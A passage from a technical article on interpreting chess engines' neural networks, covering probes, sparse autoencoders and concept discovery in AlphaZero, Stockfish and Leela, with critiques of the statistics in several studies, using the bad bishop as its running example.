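Another way to add detail is to give every piece a value for each square. In *On The Value of Chess Squares*, Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023) trained a small network whose only inputs are a piece's type, colour and square. They took positions from more than 2,000 grandmaster games and paired each piece with Stockfish 16's score for the whole position. The network isn't a readable formula, but it has so few possible inputs that its outputs fit on a set of boards with one number per square.

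Many of the numbers match what players teach. White's knights are weakest in the corners and get stronger as they approach the opponent's side, and pawns gain value once they pass the fourth rank. Gupta and colleagues also report that advanced pawns are more dangerous on the kingside than on the queenside, which is less familiar.

The prediction that minimises squared error for "white knight on f5" is the average score of all positions with a white knight there. That average doesn't measure what the knight contributes. Players tend to put a knight on f5 when they are already attacking, so the average would be high even if the knight added nothing. The same problem affects the separate analysis of more than 2,000 games played by Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023. Scores with his white knight on f5 tend to favour White, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence for the square.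 But Carlsen usually outplays his opponents, so these scores should be compared with the average score in his other positions.

This kind of table can't identify the bad bishop, because it gives a black bishop on c8 the same value in A and B. Tang and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by ignoring the rest of the board. They trained networks to predict how the score changes when a piece is removed, so the knight gets no credit for an attack that would exist without it. In games it had not trained on, a network with Gupta's design was off by 78 centipawns on average. Two variants with an additional layer improved on this by less than one centipawn, while a network that also received the whole board reduced the error to 65. The main obstacle was therefore the missing information about the rest of the board. However, the network that uses this information summarizes the board in 512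 unlabeled numbers, so it is no easier to read than the engine.

The fits from 2022 and 2023 are out of date as descriptions of current engines. The networks in Stockfish 18 and 19 have inputs for pairs of pieces, which Stockfish 14.1's network lacked, and their developers trained them on different data. Repeating the fit on Stockfish 19 could give an r² higher or lower than 0.497, and we can't tell which from the older fit.

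A new fit could use Stockfish 19's scores and an older version's handwritten terms for the same positions, with the product of the bishop and its blocked pawns as an extra column. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing network using concepts from Stockfish 8, points out that an old engine's playing strength doesn't matter when its terms are used only to describe positions.

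## Testing a network's hidden layers for known concepts

A surrogate formula only approximates an engine's scores, so it can't show whether the network computes something like "the number of pawns on the bishop's colour" on the way to its score. Researchers can test for this with probes, which are simple models that predict a concept from a network's activations. Probes have detected many human concepts in AlphaZero, but they predicted pawn concepts poorly, including the one closest to the bad bishop.

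### How to train a probe

The standard procedure for chess comes from McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. It has four steps:

1. Label positions with the concept. The researchers used 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and programmed another 116 themselves, such as "has an isolated pawn". They applied these programs to positions from 100,000 human games.
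2. Run each position through the network and record the activations. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, and each block produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total.
3. Train a probe on 100,000 positions. For a numerical concept, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations. For a yes/no concept, it converts the sum into a probability.
4. Score the probe on 30,000 other positions.

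For numerical concepts, the score is r². For yes/no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of yes and no examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.5.

Let $z_n$ be the activations for position n, and let $c_n$ be the value of the concept. Leaving out a small penalty on b, a numerical probe minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

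The second part is a penalty that makes the probe sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could match almost any labelling of a few hundred positions, including a random one. Guid's 200 expert-labelled bishops would therefore be far too few to train such a probe, so researchers prefer concepts that a program can label.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved during training. They plotted each concept's scores on a grid, with one axis for the block and the other for the training step.

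### Why the score needs controls

A network computes its activations from the board, so they can't contain information that the board lacks. Each layer can only lose information or make some of it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this with encrypting an image, which preserves the information but makes it much harder to understand. A probe's score depends on how accessible the concept is, and the concept may already be fairly accessible on the raw board.

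The earlier example of the bishop on c8 (b) and the pawn on e6 (p) shows how misleading a score can be on its own. Suppose each piece is there in half of the positions, independently of the other. The concept "both are there" is the product bp. The best weighted sum of the two inputs is

$$\hat c = 0.5\,b + 0.5\,p - 0.25$$

The linear probe on the raw board is off by 0.25 in every position, but its r² is still 2/3. If a hidden layer contains the unit max(0, b + p − 1), a probe on that layer reaches an r² of 1. A hidden-layer probe that scored only 2/3 would therefore give no evidence that the network had combined the bishop with the pawn, because the evidence comes from the improvement over the raw board.

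McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the network's input and on the layers of the untrained network, whose weights were random. Even random layers turn the board into a much longer list of numbers, some of which may happen to combine the right pieces. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the version of the study published a year later, reports that many concepts score low on both controls and much higher in the trained network.

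The third control replaces the concept with random targets, and its score was zero everywhere. This control is weaker than the other two because the targets for the test positions are also random, so no probe could predict them. It would reveal a mistake such as the same labelled position appearing in both the training and test sets, but it can't show whether the network computed a concept.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

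AlphaZero never saw Stockfish's evaluation during training. Yet once the network has trained for 64,000 steps, its activations after ten blocks predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. At an r² of 0.75, the typical prediction error is half the score's standard deviation.

We can learn little about bad bishops from this result, because material probably dominates the total, as it does in Stockfish 14.1's handwritten evaluation. A probe could miss the terms for bishops and pawns entirely and still predict the total very well.

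Different concepts become readable at different layers of the network. The table uses McGrath and colleagues' findings, but its bishop pair entry relies on a description of their plot in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026).

| Concept | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
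| The side to move can capture the queen | High accuracy, which rises over the first blocks |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
| Bishop pair | Clearest in the middle and late layers, very late in training |
| Stockfish 8's threats and imbalance terms | r² peaks in an early block and then falls sharply |
| Own pawns on the colour of the side's only bishop | Low r² even at its best |

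For many concepts, the scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, they rise quickly across the network's first ten blocks and level off in the later ones. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that are not on their list of concepts.

The scores for threats and imbalance fall, perhaps because the network uses these quantities in an early block and then discards them, or perhaps because it keeps them in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Either way, someone who probed only the last block could wrongly conclude that the network never computes them.

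### Why the pawn concepts scored badly

One of the custom concepts fits positions A and B closely. It counts a side's pawns on squares of its bishop's colour and applies only when the side has a single bishop. For Black, the count is 3 in A and 0 in B.

This concept also tests for an interaction. Let L and D be the numbers of the side's pawns on light and dark squares, and let s be 1 if its bishop moves on light squares and 0 if it moves on dark ones. The count is then

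$$c = sL + (1-s)D$$

L and D are simple sums over the input, but the products sL and sD are not. A network can compute sL with a single unit, max(0, L − 8(1 − s)), because a side never has more than eight pawns. A high score in a hidden layer and a low score on the input would have been good evidence that AlphaZero combines information about the bishop and its pawns.

The score was low at every layer. McGrath and colleagues report that the concepts with low scores are disproportionately about pawns. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which they say affects pawn concepts more because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. They plot the results for concepts such as doubled, isolated and passed pawns but don't print the values, so the text doesn't allow an exact comparison between pawn concepts.

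We can check how this would work. Suppose an activation is 1 in a fraction p of positions and 0 in the rest, and that it should have a weight of 1 in the probe. If it is independent of the other activations, the penalty reduces its weight to

$$w = \max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda}{2\,p(1-p)}\right)$$

With λ = 0.01, the largest penalty the researchers tried for numerical concepts, an activation on in 20% of positions keeps 97% of its weight. One on in 1% keeps about half, and one on in 0.5% loses all of it. The penalty therefore removes rare contributions first. A concept that sums many rare contributions, such as one for each square where a pawn might stand, can lose much of its score. The effect is weaker for activations with large values, which need smaller weights, and AlphaZero's activations can reach 15.

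The piece counts give the best evidence that the penalty makes the sparse probe miss information that is present. One side's material, counted with the usual piece values, is easy to predict from every layer, including the input. The difference between the two sides' material becomes predictable only after training. But the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so the input must already contain it in exactly the form that the probe is built to detect. The sparse probe misses it anyway, so its low score for a pawn concept could be a similar failure.

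McGrath and colleagues randomly assigned individual positions, rather than whole games, to the training and test sets, so the two sets can contain positions from the same game with the same pawns. This would tend to raise the scores for pawn concepts, so the sampling can't explain the low scores.

A third explanation, besides a faulty probe or a missing concept, is that AlphaZero may represent how much the pawns restrict the bishop but not how many there are. Guid's experts weighted pawns on d5, e6 and a6 at 24, 16 and 2, whereas the probed concept counts all three equally. Suppose each of these pawns is present in half of the positions, independently of the others, and a layer keeps only the experts' weighted total. A perfect probe would then predict the plain count with an r² of 0.70, even though the layer contained the more useful concept.

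The low score is therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero lacks the concept of a bad bishop, but these probes provide no evidence that it has the concept either. The sparse probe could be tested on the number of a side's pawns on light squares, which it should be able to predict from the raw board because the number is an exact sum of inputs. If it fails, the sparsity penalty is the cause. If it succeeds, the next step would be to probe the hidden layers for the experts' weighted total, with and without the penalty.

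### A capturable queen behind the largest errors

A probe's errors can also reveal a mismatch between the label and what the network represents. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 15 test positions out of 30,000 (0.05%) where the probe for Stockfish 8's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

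Stockfish's search plays out exchanges, so its handwritten evaluation doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be captured, whereas AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network does. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, but the activations it used also reflected the threat to the queen.

Twelve positions from one probe are a small sample, but the researchers did not search for a striking case. They used the first combination of concept, block and training step they tried, and did not adjust the cutoff. Inspecting a probe's errors could also help with the bishop's pawns. If the largest errors involved bishops outside their pawn chains, for example, that would suggest that the network represents the restriction on the bishop rather than the number of pawns.

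### Probes of Stockfish's network

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* probes the NNUE network of Stockfish 14.1 in two places, the input and the end of the first layer. Pálsson and Björnsson did not probe deeper layers because the activations there are more compressed and each position passes through only one of eight small networks. They used the same 100,000 positions as for their surrogate formulas. Their probes penalize the squares of the weights, which shrinks large weights but doesn't force many to be zero. This should interfere less with detecting a concept that is spread over many activations.

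Every concept they tested was easier to predict after the first layer than from the input. In the largest contrast they describe, the probe's score for the handwritten term "winnable" more than quadrupled from the input to after the first layer, while its score for "space", another handwritten term, hardly changed. "Winnable" had also mattered far more than "space" in their surrogate formula.

Pálsson and Björnsson reasonably take the improvement as a sign that the network learns to represent these concepts, but it doesn't prove that the first layer combines pieces in new ways. Before clipping, each number in this layer is a weighted sum of inputs, so a probe's weighted sum of these numbers is also a weighted sum of inputs. Without clipping, a probe on the input could do at least as well, given unlimited data. Clipping is the only step in this layer that adds anything such a probe couldn't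 express.

Much of the improvement could instead come from the probe being easier to train. Most of the input's entries are zero, and each is tied to a particular king square. A probe on the input has to learn separately what a bishop on c8 means with the king on g7 and with the king on h7. The network's training has probably given these two inputs similar weights already, so a probe on the first layer can learn about both from fewer positions. Probing a first layer with random weights or repeating the comparison with many more positions would help to separate these effects.

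The researchers also scored the probes separately for the network's eight piece-count groups. Material scored well in every group. "Winnable" and passed pawns scored better with fewer pieces on the board. King safety and threats generally scored low, but did somewhat better with many pieces and improved again in the group with five to eight pieces.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that "winnable" and passed pawns become more relevant to the model as the board empties, but the scores alone don't establish this. The first layer's weights are the same in all eight groups, so the differences come from the positions. An r² also depends on how much a concept varies. Suppose the average squared error for passed pawns is 0.01 in every group. If the concept's variance is 0.02 in the opening and 0.10 in the endgame, r² rises from 0.5 to 0.9 although the probe is no more precise. Passed pawns are rare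 early in a game, so greater variance may explain at least part of the increase.

These results also need to be repeated on a current version, because with the pair inputs of Stockfish 18 and 19, a simple probe on the raw input could detect some bad bishops before the network computes anything. A probe on the first layer would have to beat this higher baseline to count as evidence.

### Small boards, Leela and a 2025 transformer

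AlphaZero's network isn't public, so other researchers have applied the method to networks they could train or download. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained small networks on two reduced versions of chess, with boards of 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 squares. They tested the networks for four concepts, using 500,000 positions for each.

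The network for the smaller board learned to draw almost every game against itself, which is the correct result with best play. Yet its activations only weakly encoded whether the player was in check, so strong play doesn't guarantee that a probe will find even a basic concept. In the larger network, probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the network's size and its skip connections, which copy information from one layer to the next, preserved enough information about the board for probes to detect these concepts. Without the untrained network as a control, the network would have appeared to learn both concepts during training.

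For full-size chess, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, probed older Leela networks with the same design as AlphaZero. They tested 12 versions from different stages of training for eight concepts, with random labels as a control. The results closely resembled AlphaZero's. The network first learned to represent being in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. Concepts about pawns, including doubled pawns, were more strongly represented in the earlier layers. The probes used a sparsity penalty like McGrath and colleagues', so probes with such a penalty can detect at least some pawn concepts. The same may not hold for a bad bishop, which involves pieces that may be far apart, whereas doubled pawns involve only pawns on the same file.

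In later work on Leela, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) trains one probe for each layer to study how the network looks ahead. These probes multiply activations by each other, so they could compute a relation between a bishop and a pawn themselves. The controls therefore matter even more for them than for probes that take a weighted sum. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) instead breaks the network's computations into many small features without starting from named concepts.

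*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test of strategic concepts. It probes a transformer with 270 million weights that takes the position as a line of text and plays at grandmaster level without search. The labels came from test positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme, and three of the six themes the study used are about pawns.

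The researchers compared three kinds of probe. The first, a "concept vector", is a sparse weighted sum that should be higher for positions with the theme than for those without it. The second is logistic regression, and the third is a small neural network that uses the activations for the whole text. They also tested the probes on Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, so that memorized openings wouldn't help.

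| Theme | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Concept vector, tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 82% | 67% | 75% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 85% | 77% | 65% | 76% |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83% | 77% | 63% | 77% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 80% | 62% | 72% |

Pawn themes were detected as accurately as the others, unlike in AlphaZero. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, at around 80–85%, and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as humans do, while the deeper ones develop alien representations. They attribute the lower accuracy on Chess960 to the network's reliance on memorized patterns.

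Both conclusions go further than the evidence. The study reports no probe of the raw board, and an early layer may score well simply because it is still close to the board. The fall in later layers resembles what happened to AlphaZero's imbalance term, so those layers may drop the information because the network has already used it. The drop on Chess960 may come from the probes, since a probe trained on standard positions can fail on unfamiliar ones even if the network represents both equally well. The Chess960 set also has only 40 positions for each theme.

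The results depend heavily on the choice of probe. The small neural network was 12 to 18 points less accurate than logistic regression on the themes in the table, even though it receives all the same activations and more, and with suitable weights could make nearly the same predictions. Since logistic regression can extract the information from those activations, the neural network's lower accuracy must come from training it on a limited number of positions.

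Probes can also compare settings of a single network. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a model that imitates human players of different strengths. Under linear probing, the model's representation of the overall evaluation changes with the chosen strength, while its representations of concepts that shouldn't depend on skill stay the same. Such a comparison uses the same probing method for each setting, so the method's weaknesses are less likely to explain the difference.

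### What a good score leaves open

If a probe does well on new positions and clearly beats the same probe on both the raw board and an untrained network, then training has made the concept, or something closely related to it, easier to extract from that layer. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that there is no fixed r² at which a concept counts as present, and they put more trust in a sharp rise in r² from one layer or training step to the next.

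"Something closely related" is a serious qualification for the bad bishop. In ordinary games, bad bishops often occur together with blocked central pawns and with many pawns on the bishop's colour. A probe trained to detect bad bishops could succeed by using either of these, and new positions from similar games wouldn't expose the substitution. Positions A and B would help to, together with the variant of A that has Black's pawns on f7, g6 and h7:

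| | A | B | A with pawns on f7, g6 and h7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad bishop | Yes | No | No |
| Black pawns on the bishop's colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Black's blocked central pawns | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A probe that depends only on the number of pawns would give A and the variant the same answer, and one that depends only on blocked pawns would give A and B the same answer. Only a probe that responds to the combination can get all three right. Three positions aren't enough for a real test, but a program could generate thousands of such triples and check that the pieces and pawns are otherwise similar.

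Errors in the labels also limit the result. The best rules from Guid's study agreed with the experts on 94% of positions. If a program used these rules to label bad bishops and made errors at the same rate, a probe that matched the experts perfectly would have an accuracy of only 94%, or 0.88 on McGrath and colleagues' scale. A lower score could be due to the network, the probe or the rules. To tell which, it would help to show a strong player the positions where the probe and the rules disagree.

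Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the concept can be read from the layer, not that the engine uses it to choose a move.

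## Finding concepts that nobody defined in advance

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this risks overlooking other concepts in AlphaZero's network and biases their findings towards the ones on their list. For example, a network may assess how much the pawns restrict a bishop, or how much danger a king is in, using a rule that matches no handwritten term. A probe for a handwritten term can't reveal that rule.

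The alternative is to look for patterns in the activations first and name them afterwards, but naming them has proved much harder than finding them.

### Splitting activations into parts that add up

After each block, AlphaZero's network holds 256 numbers for each square, none of them negative. McGrath and colleagues simplified these with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every square's list of numbers as a sum of a few fixed lists called factors. It solves

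$$\min_{\Omega,\,F\,\ge\,0}\ \lVert Z-\Omega F\rVert^2$$

Z contains the activations, with one row for each of the 640,000 squares in 10,000 positions. F contains 36 factors, and Ω gives the amount of each factor in each square. Because none of these values is negative, the factors can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. For any one position, the amounts of a factor form an 8 × 8 map that researchers can lay over the board.

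Some of these maps make sense to a chess player. In the first block, one factor marks diagonal moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. Detecting longer moves takes more blocks, because each layer only combines neighbouring squares. A factor in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

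A complete map of diagonal moves would show that Black's bishop is less mobile in position A than in B, but not whether pawns or pieces block it, or how long they are likely to stay there.

McGrath and colleagues obtained 36 factors for each of 20 blocks, 720 in total, and most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number, that the activations for a square may no longer describe that square, or that some factors are too complex to understand without the earlier ones. Another possible reason is that the objective rewards low total error, so the factors capture patterns that are common or have large activations. A pattern that occurs on one square in a thousand hardly affects the error, even if it changes the engine's score a lot. A bad bishop could easily be too rare to get its own factor.

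### Rewriting activations as a few active features

A sparse autoencoder does roughly the opposite of this compression. It rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The motivation is that a network may represent more concepts than it has numbers, so that each number mixes several of them. If h is the original list of activations, the autoencoder computes features f and then a reconstruction ĥ:

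$$f=\max(0,\ W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is its column in $W_d$.

The penalty can mislead a search for interactions between pieces. Suppose the activations are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the bishop on c8 and one for the pawn on e6. Suppose also that the penalty for each feature is λ times its activation times the length of its direction, which is a common choice. When both pieces are present, two separate features give a total penalty of 2λ, while a single feature for the pair has a direction of length √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore learn a "bishop and pawn" feature even though the network hasn't combined the two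 pieces.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used this version of the penalty on older, convolutional Leela networks. The aim was to find features behind the network's plans. Each training example joins the activations for a starting position to those for a later position, taken from either a better or a worse line. The features come in two groups, c for what the lines have in common and d for what distinguishes them. An extra penalty enforces the division:

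$$\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1+\lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1$$

The plus and minus signs stand for the better and the worse line. The first part is zero if the common features are equal in both lines, and the second is zero if no distinguishing feature is active in both.

In position A, the better line might bring White's knight to c5 while the worse one leaves it on e2, so the knight's new square should appear in d. Black's bad bishop is much of the reason c5 is a good square, but it would probably appear in c, because the pawns hardly change in either line. This kind of contrast therefore works better for features that change during a plan than for the lasting ones that motivate it.

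On average, 73 of the 2,048 features were active, and the reconstruction had an r² of 0.81. Poupart hand-picked a few features and looked at the 16 cases where each was most active. One feature was active on a king, on a traditionally safe square for it and on the path between them, which Poupart linked to protection. Another seemed to involve threats by rooks. We can't tell from hand-picked examples how many of the other features are readable, or whether these two interpretations still fit when the features are only weakly active.

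The contrast barely worked. Poupart trained a simple probe to tell from the features whether a position came from the better or the worse line. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57 with the distinguishing features and 0.54 with the common ones. Guessing between equally frequent classes gives about 0.5. Some features were also useless as concepts. One was mostly active on the corner square a1, and another was active almost everywhere on the board in one line.

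Two studies from 2026 decomposed transformers and got better results. Both used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so that each feature describes a step in the computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applied them to a recent Leela network and decomposed its attention layers in a similar way. Three players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, then scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency (being active in similar situations), compared with 3.73 for attention features and 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. The readable features were mostly simple, with average complexity scores of only 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for attention features, compared with 1.45 for neurons.

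In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves. Many correspond to tactical patterns such as forks and pins, and are most active on the squares involved. The researchers published the first 20 features from each layer. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this gives readers a fairer impression than Poupart's selection. However, they call their interpretability results preliminary and do not report how often a feature's name fits. Since Maia-3 imitates people, its features may also reflect how humans choose moves more than what makes a position good.

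### Directions that separate chosen plans from rejected ones

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to teach grandmasters the concepts they found. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They looked for directions that explain why the engine's search prefers one line of play to another.

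In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that they selected positions by having AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training preferred different moves. Any concept behind the final network's preference is likely one that AlphaZero learned late.

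For each position, the researchers took the line that AlphaZero's search chose and one that it rejected as clearly worse. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the activations at step t of the two lines. The direction is the solution to

$$\min_v\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

where T is 5 or 10. The chosen line must therefore score at least as high on the concept as the rejected one at every step. As with the sparse probes, minimising the sum of absolute values makes most of v's entries zero. For concepts that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The full version also compares the chosen line with rejected ones that branch off later.

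As written, v = 0 satisfies every condition, so a working version needs another constraint, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. Even then, some direction will almost always separate the two lines, whether or not a concept explains the choice. This is because one position yields at most a few dozen inequalities, while v has 16,384 entries in the layer that the researchers mainly used. Schut and colleagues recognise that many of their directions represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so they used two filters.

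The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected more positions, called prototypes, in which v separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, and trained it on some of them to imitate the final version's move probabilities. If the concept is teachable, this student network should choose the final version's move more often on prototypes it hasn't seen, and should improve more than a student trained on other positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

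The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers computed the main directions, u, in the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and for the same number from grandmaster games. They then checked how well each set could reconstruct v:

$$\min_\beta\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_\gamma\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

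They kept v only if this difference was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining directions. Together, the filters left fewer than 2 in 100 directions.

A positive difference means that v is more typical of positions from AlphaZero's games than from grandmaster games. Grandmasters may still know the idea well but rarely reach positions where it applies. The directions also came from AlphaZero's games, which may bias the comparison towards AlphaZero.

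### What the four grandmasters learned

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in each round. They first spent two hours choosing moves and writing down their reasoning. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the written reasoning wasn't wrong. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names:

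| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published change for the fourth player is +6, which would be correct for 7 out of 16.

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Thirteen whole-number changes with this average, including two decreases and three zeros, must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. It is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were correct.

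A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second set was not systematically easier, but the players may have learned what kind of answer to expect. After an hour with AlphaZero's lines, a grandmaster knows that the solution is often a quiet, unnatural-looking move and can look for one in any puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that top players search for such moves anyway. The student networks did have a control group, since some trained on unrelated positions. The researchers could have run a similar test on the grandmasters by teaching each player half of their assigned concepts and then testing that player on the full set.

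Without such a comparison, the study supports the conclusion that these players chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its lines, but it can't show that the gain depended on the particular concepts the method found.

One of the puzzles shows how hard it is to say what a player learned. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, while AlphaZero first played it to g5 to provoke Black's pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but a later queen sacrifice was unusual. It is good for White if the pawn is on h6 and loses if it is on h7. Lichess' blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* argues that grandmasters may miss such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, even if they know the concept. The scoring can't distinguish weaker calculation from not knowing the concept. It can also underestimate learning, since the players often mentioned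 AlphaZero's move in the final round but then chose another.

It is also unclear whether there was a single feature to learn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactics and the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit a large share of strong moves. They concede that what the examples have in common may not be immediately clear, and that their method doesn't produce a written description of it. The player who trained on this concept went from 0 to 2 correct puzzles out of 4, which could reflect learning the concept, getting used to AlphaZero's style, or luck.

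A more direct test would be to show players new positions and ask them which ones contain the concept before they choose a move. Someone who understands bad bishops can pick out the positions that have one and explain why, even when the best move has nothing to do with the bishop.

### From a direction to a name

A direction in activation space is a list of numbers that a student can't apply at the board. *Position* (2025), a general paper on sparse autoencoders, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By this standard, a feature's name is a hypothesis about its values in every chess position, including those where the feature is weak or inactive.

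Schut and colleagues tried to describe their new concepts by linking them to known ones. They linked two concepts whenever the presence of one helped predict the presence of the other across 2,000 positions. The concept from the bishop puzzle had its strongest links with "space" and "recapture". But the whole graph contained 29% of all possible links, so a link is weak evidence of what makes a concept distinctive.

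Correlations in the data can also suggest a wrong name. McGrath and colleagues measured how individual activations vary with the pieces on the board across 1.4 million positions. One activation in the first layer can depend only on the squares around e4, yet it correlates with rooks on a1 and a8. The pattern it detects occurs mainly in certain openings, when rooks are often still in the corners. In a deeper layer, where an activation can depend on the whole board, a researcher might well include the rooks in the name.

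*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tests feature names more strictly by turning each into a rule that a program can check. Precision is the share of a feature's activations for which the rule holds. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature.

| Proposed name | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
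| Squares of the same colour as the king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The feature for square colours shows why both precision and recall matter. Its name is right every time the feature is active, but the feature is inactive on more than nine out of ten squares that fit the name, so the name must be missing some further condition. The low recall for checkmate threats may mean that the network divides them into several kinds, each with its own feature. Precision also has to be compared with how often the rule holds anyway. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's, so a random feature would reach 50% precision on that rule. Checkmate threats are rare, so 67% is a strong result for them.

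None of the published features in this test describes a pawn structure. If researchers found a feature that was active on Black's bishop in A but not in B, they could name it "bad bishop", but also "bishop next to an open path of one square", "bishop that protects a pawn" or "bishop behind a pawn on e6". To choose among these names, they would need positions where some of the descriptions apply and others don't. Language models can't yet interpret features reliably, even when given the position and the squares where a feature is active. Some features are hard for people to interpret too. Methods that search for concepts in the form of short programs avoid the naming step, because the program defines when the concept applies.

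## Testing whether a concept affects the engine's choice

A concept that a probe can predict from a network's activations may still have no effect on the engine's choice. Suppose a hidden layer contains just two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if Black's bishop is bad and 0 otherwise, and the second, $h_2$, is the number of safe squares the bishop can reach. The next layer computes Black's score as

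$$V = 0\cdot h_1 + 0.1\cdot h_2$$

A probe on this layer predicts the bad bishop perfectly. In ordinary games, V also tends to be lower when $h_1$ is 1, because bad bishops usually have few safe squares. But $h_1$ has a weight of zero, so changing it from 1 to 0 doesn't change the score. Only an intervention that changes $h_1$ but not $h_2$ would reveal this.

### How well probe accuracy predicts importance

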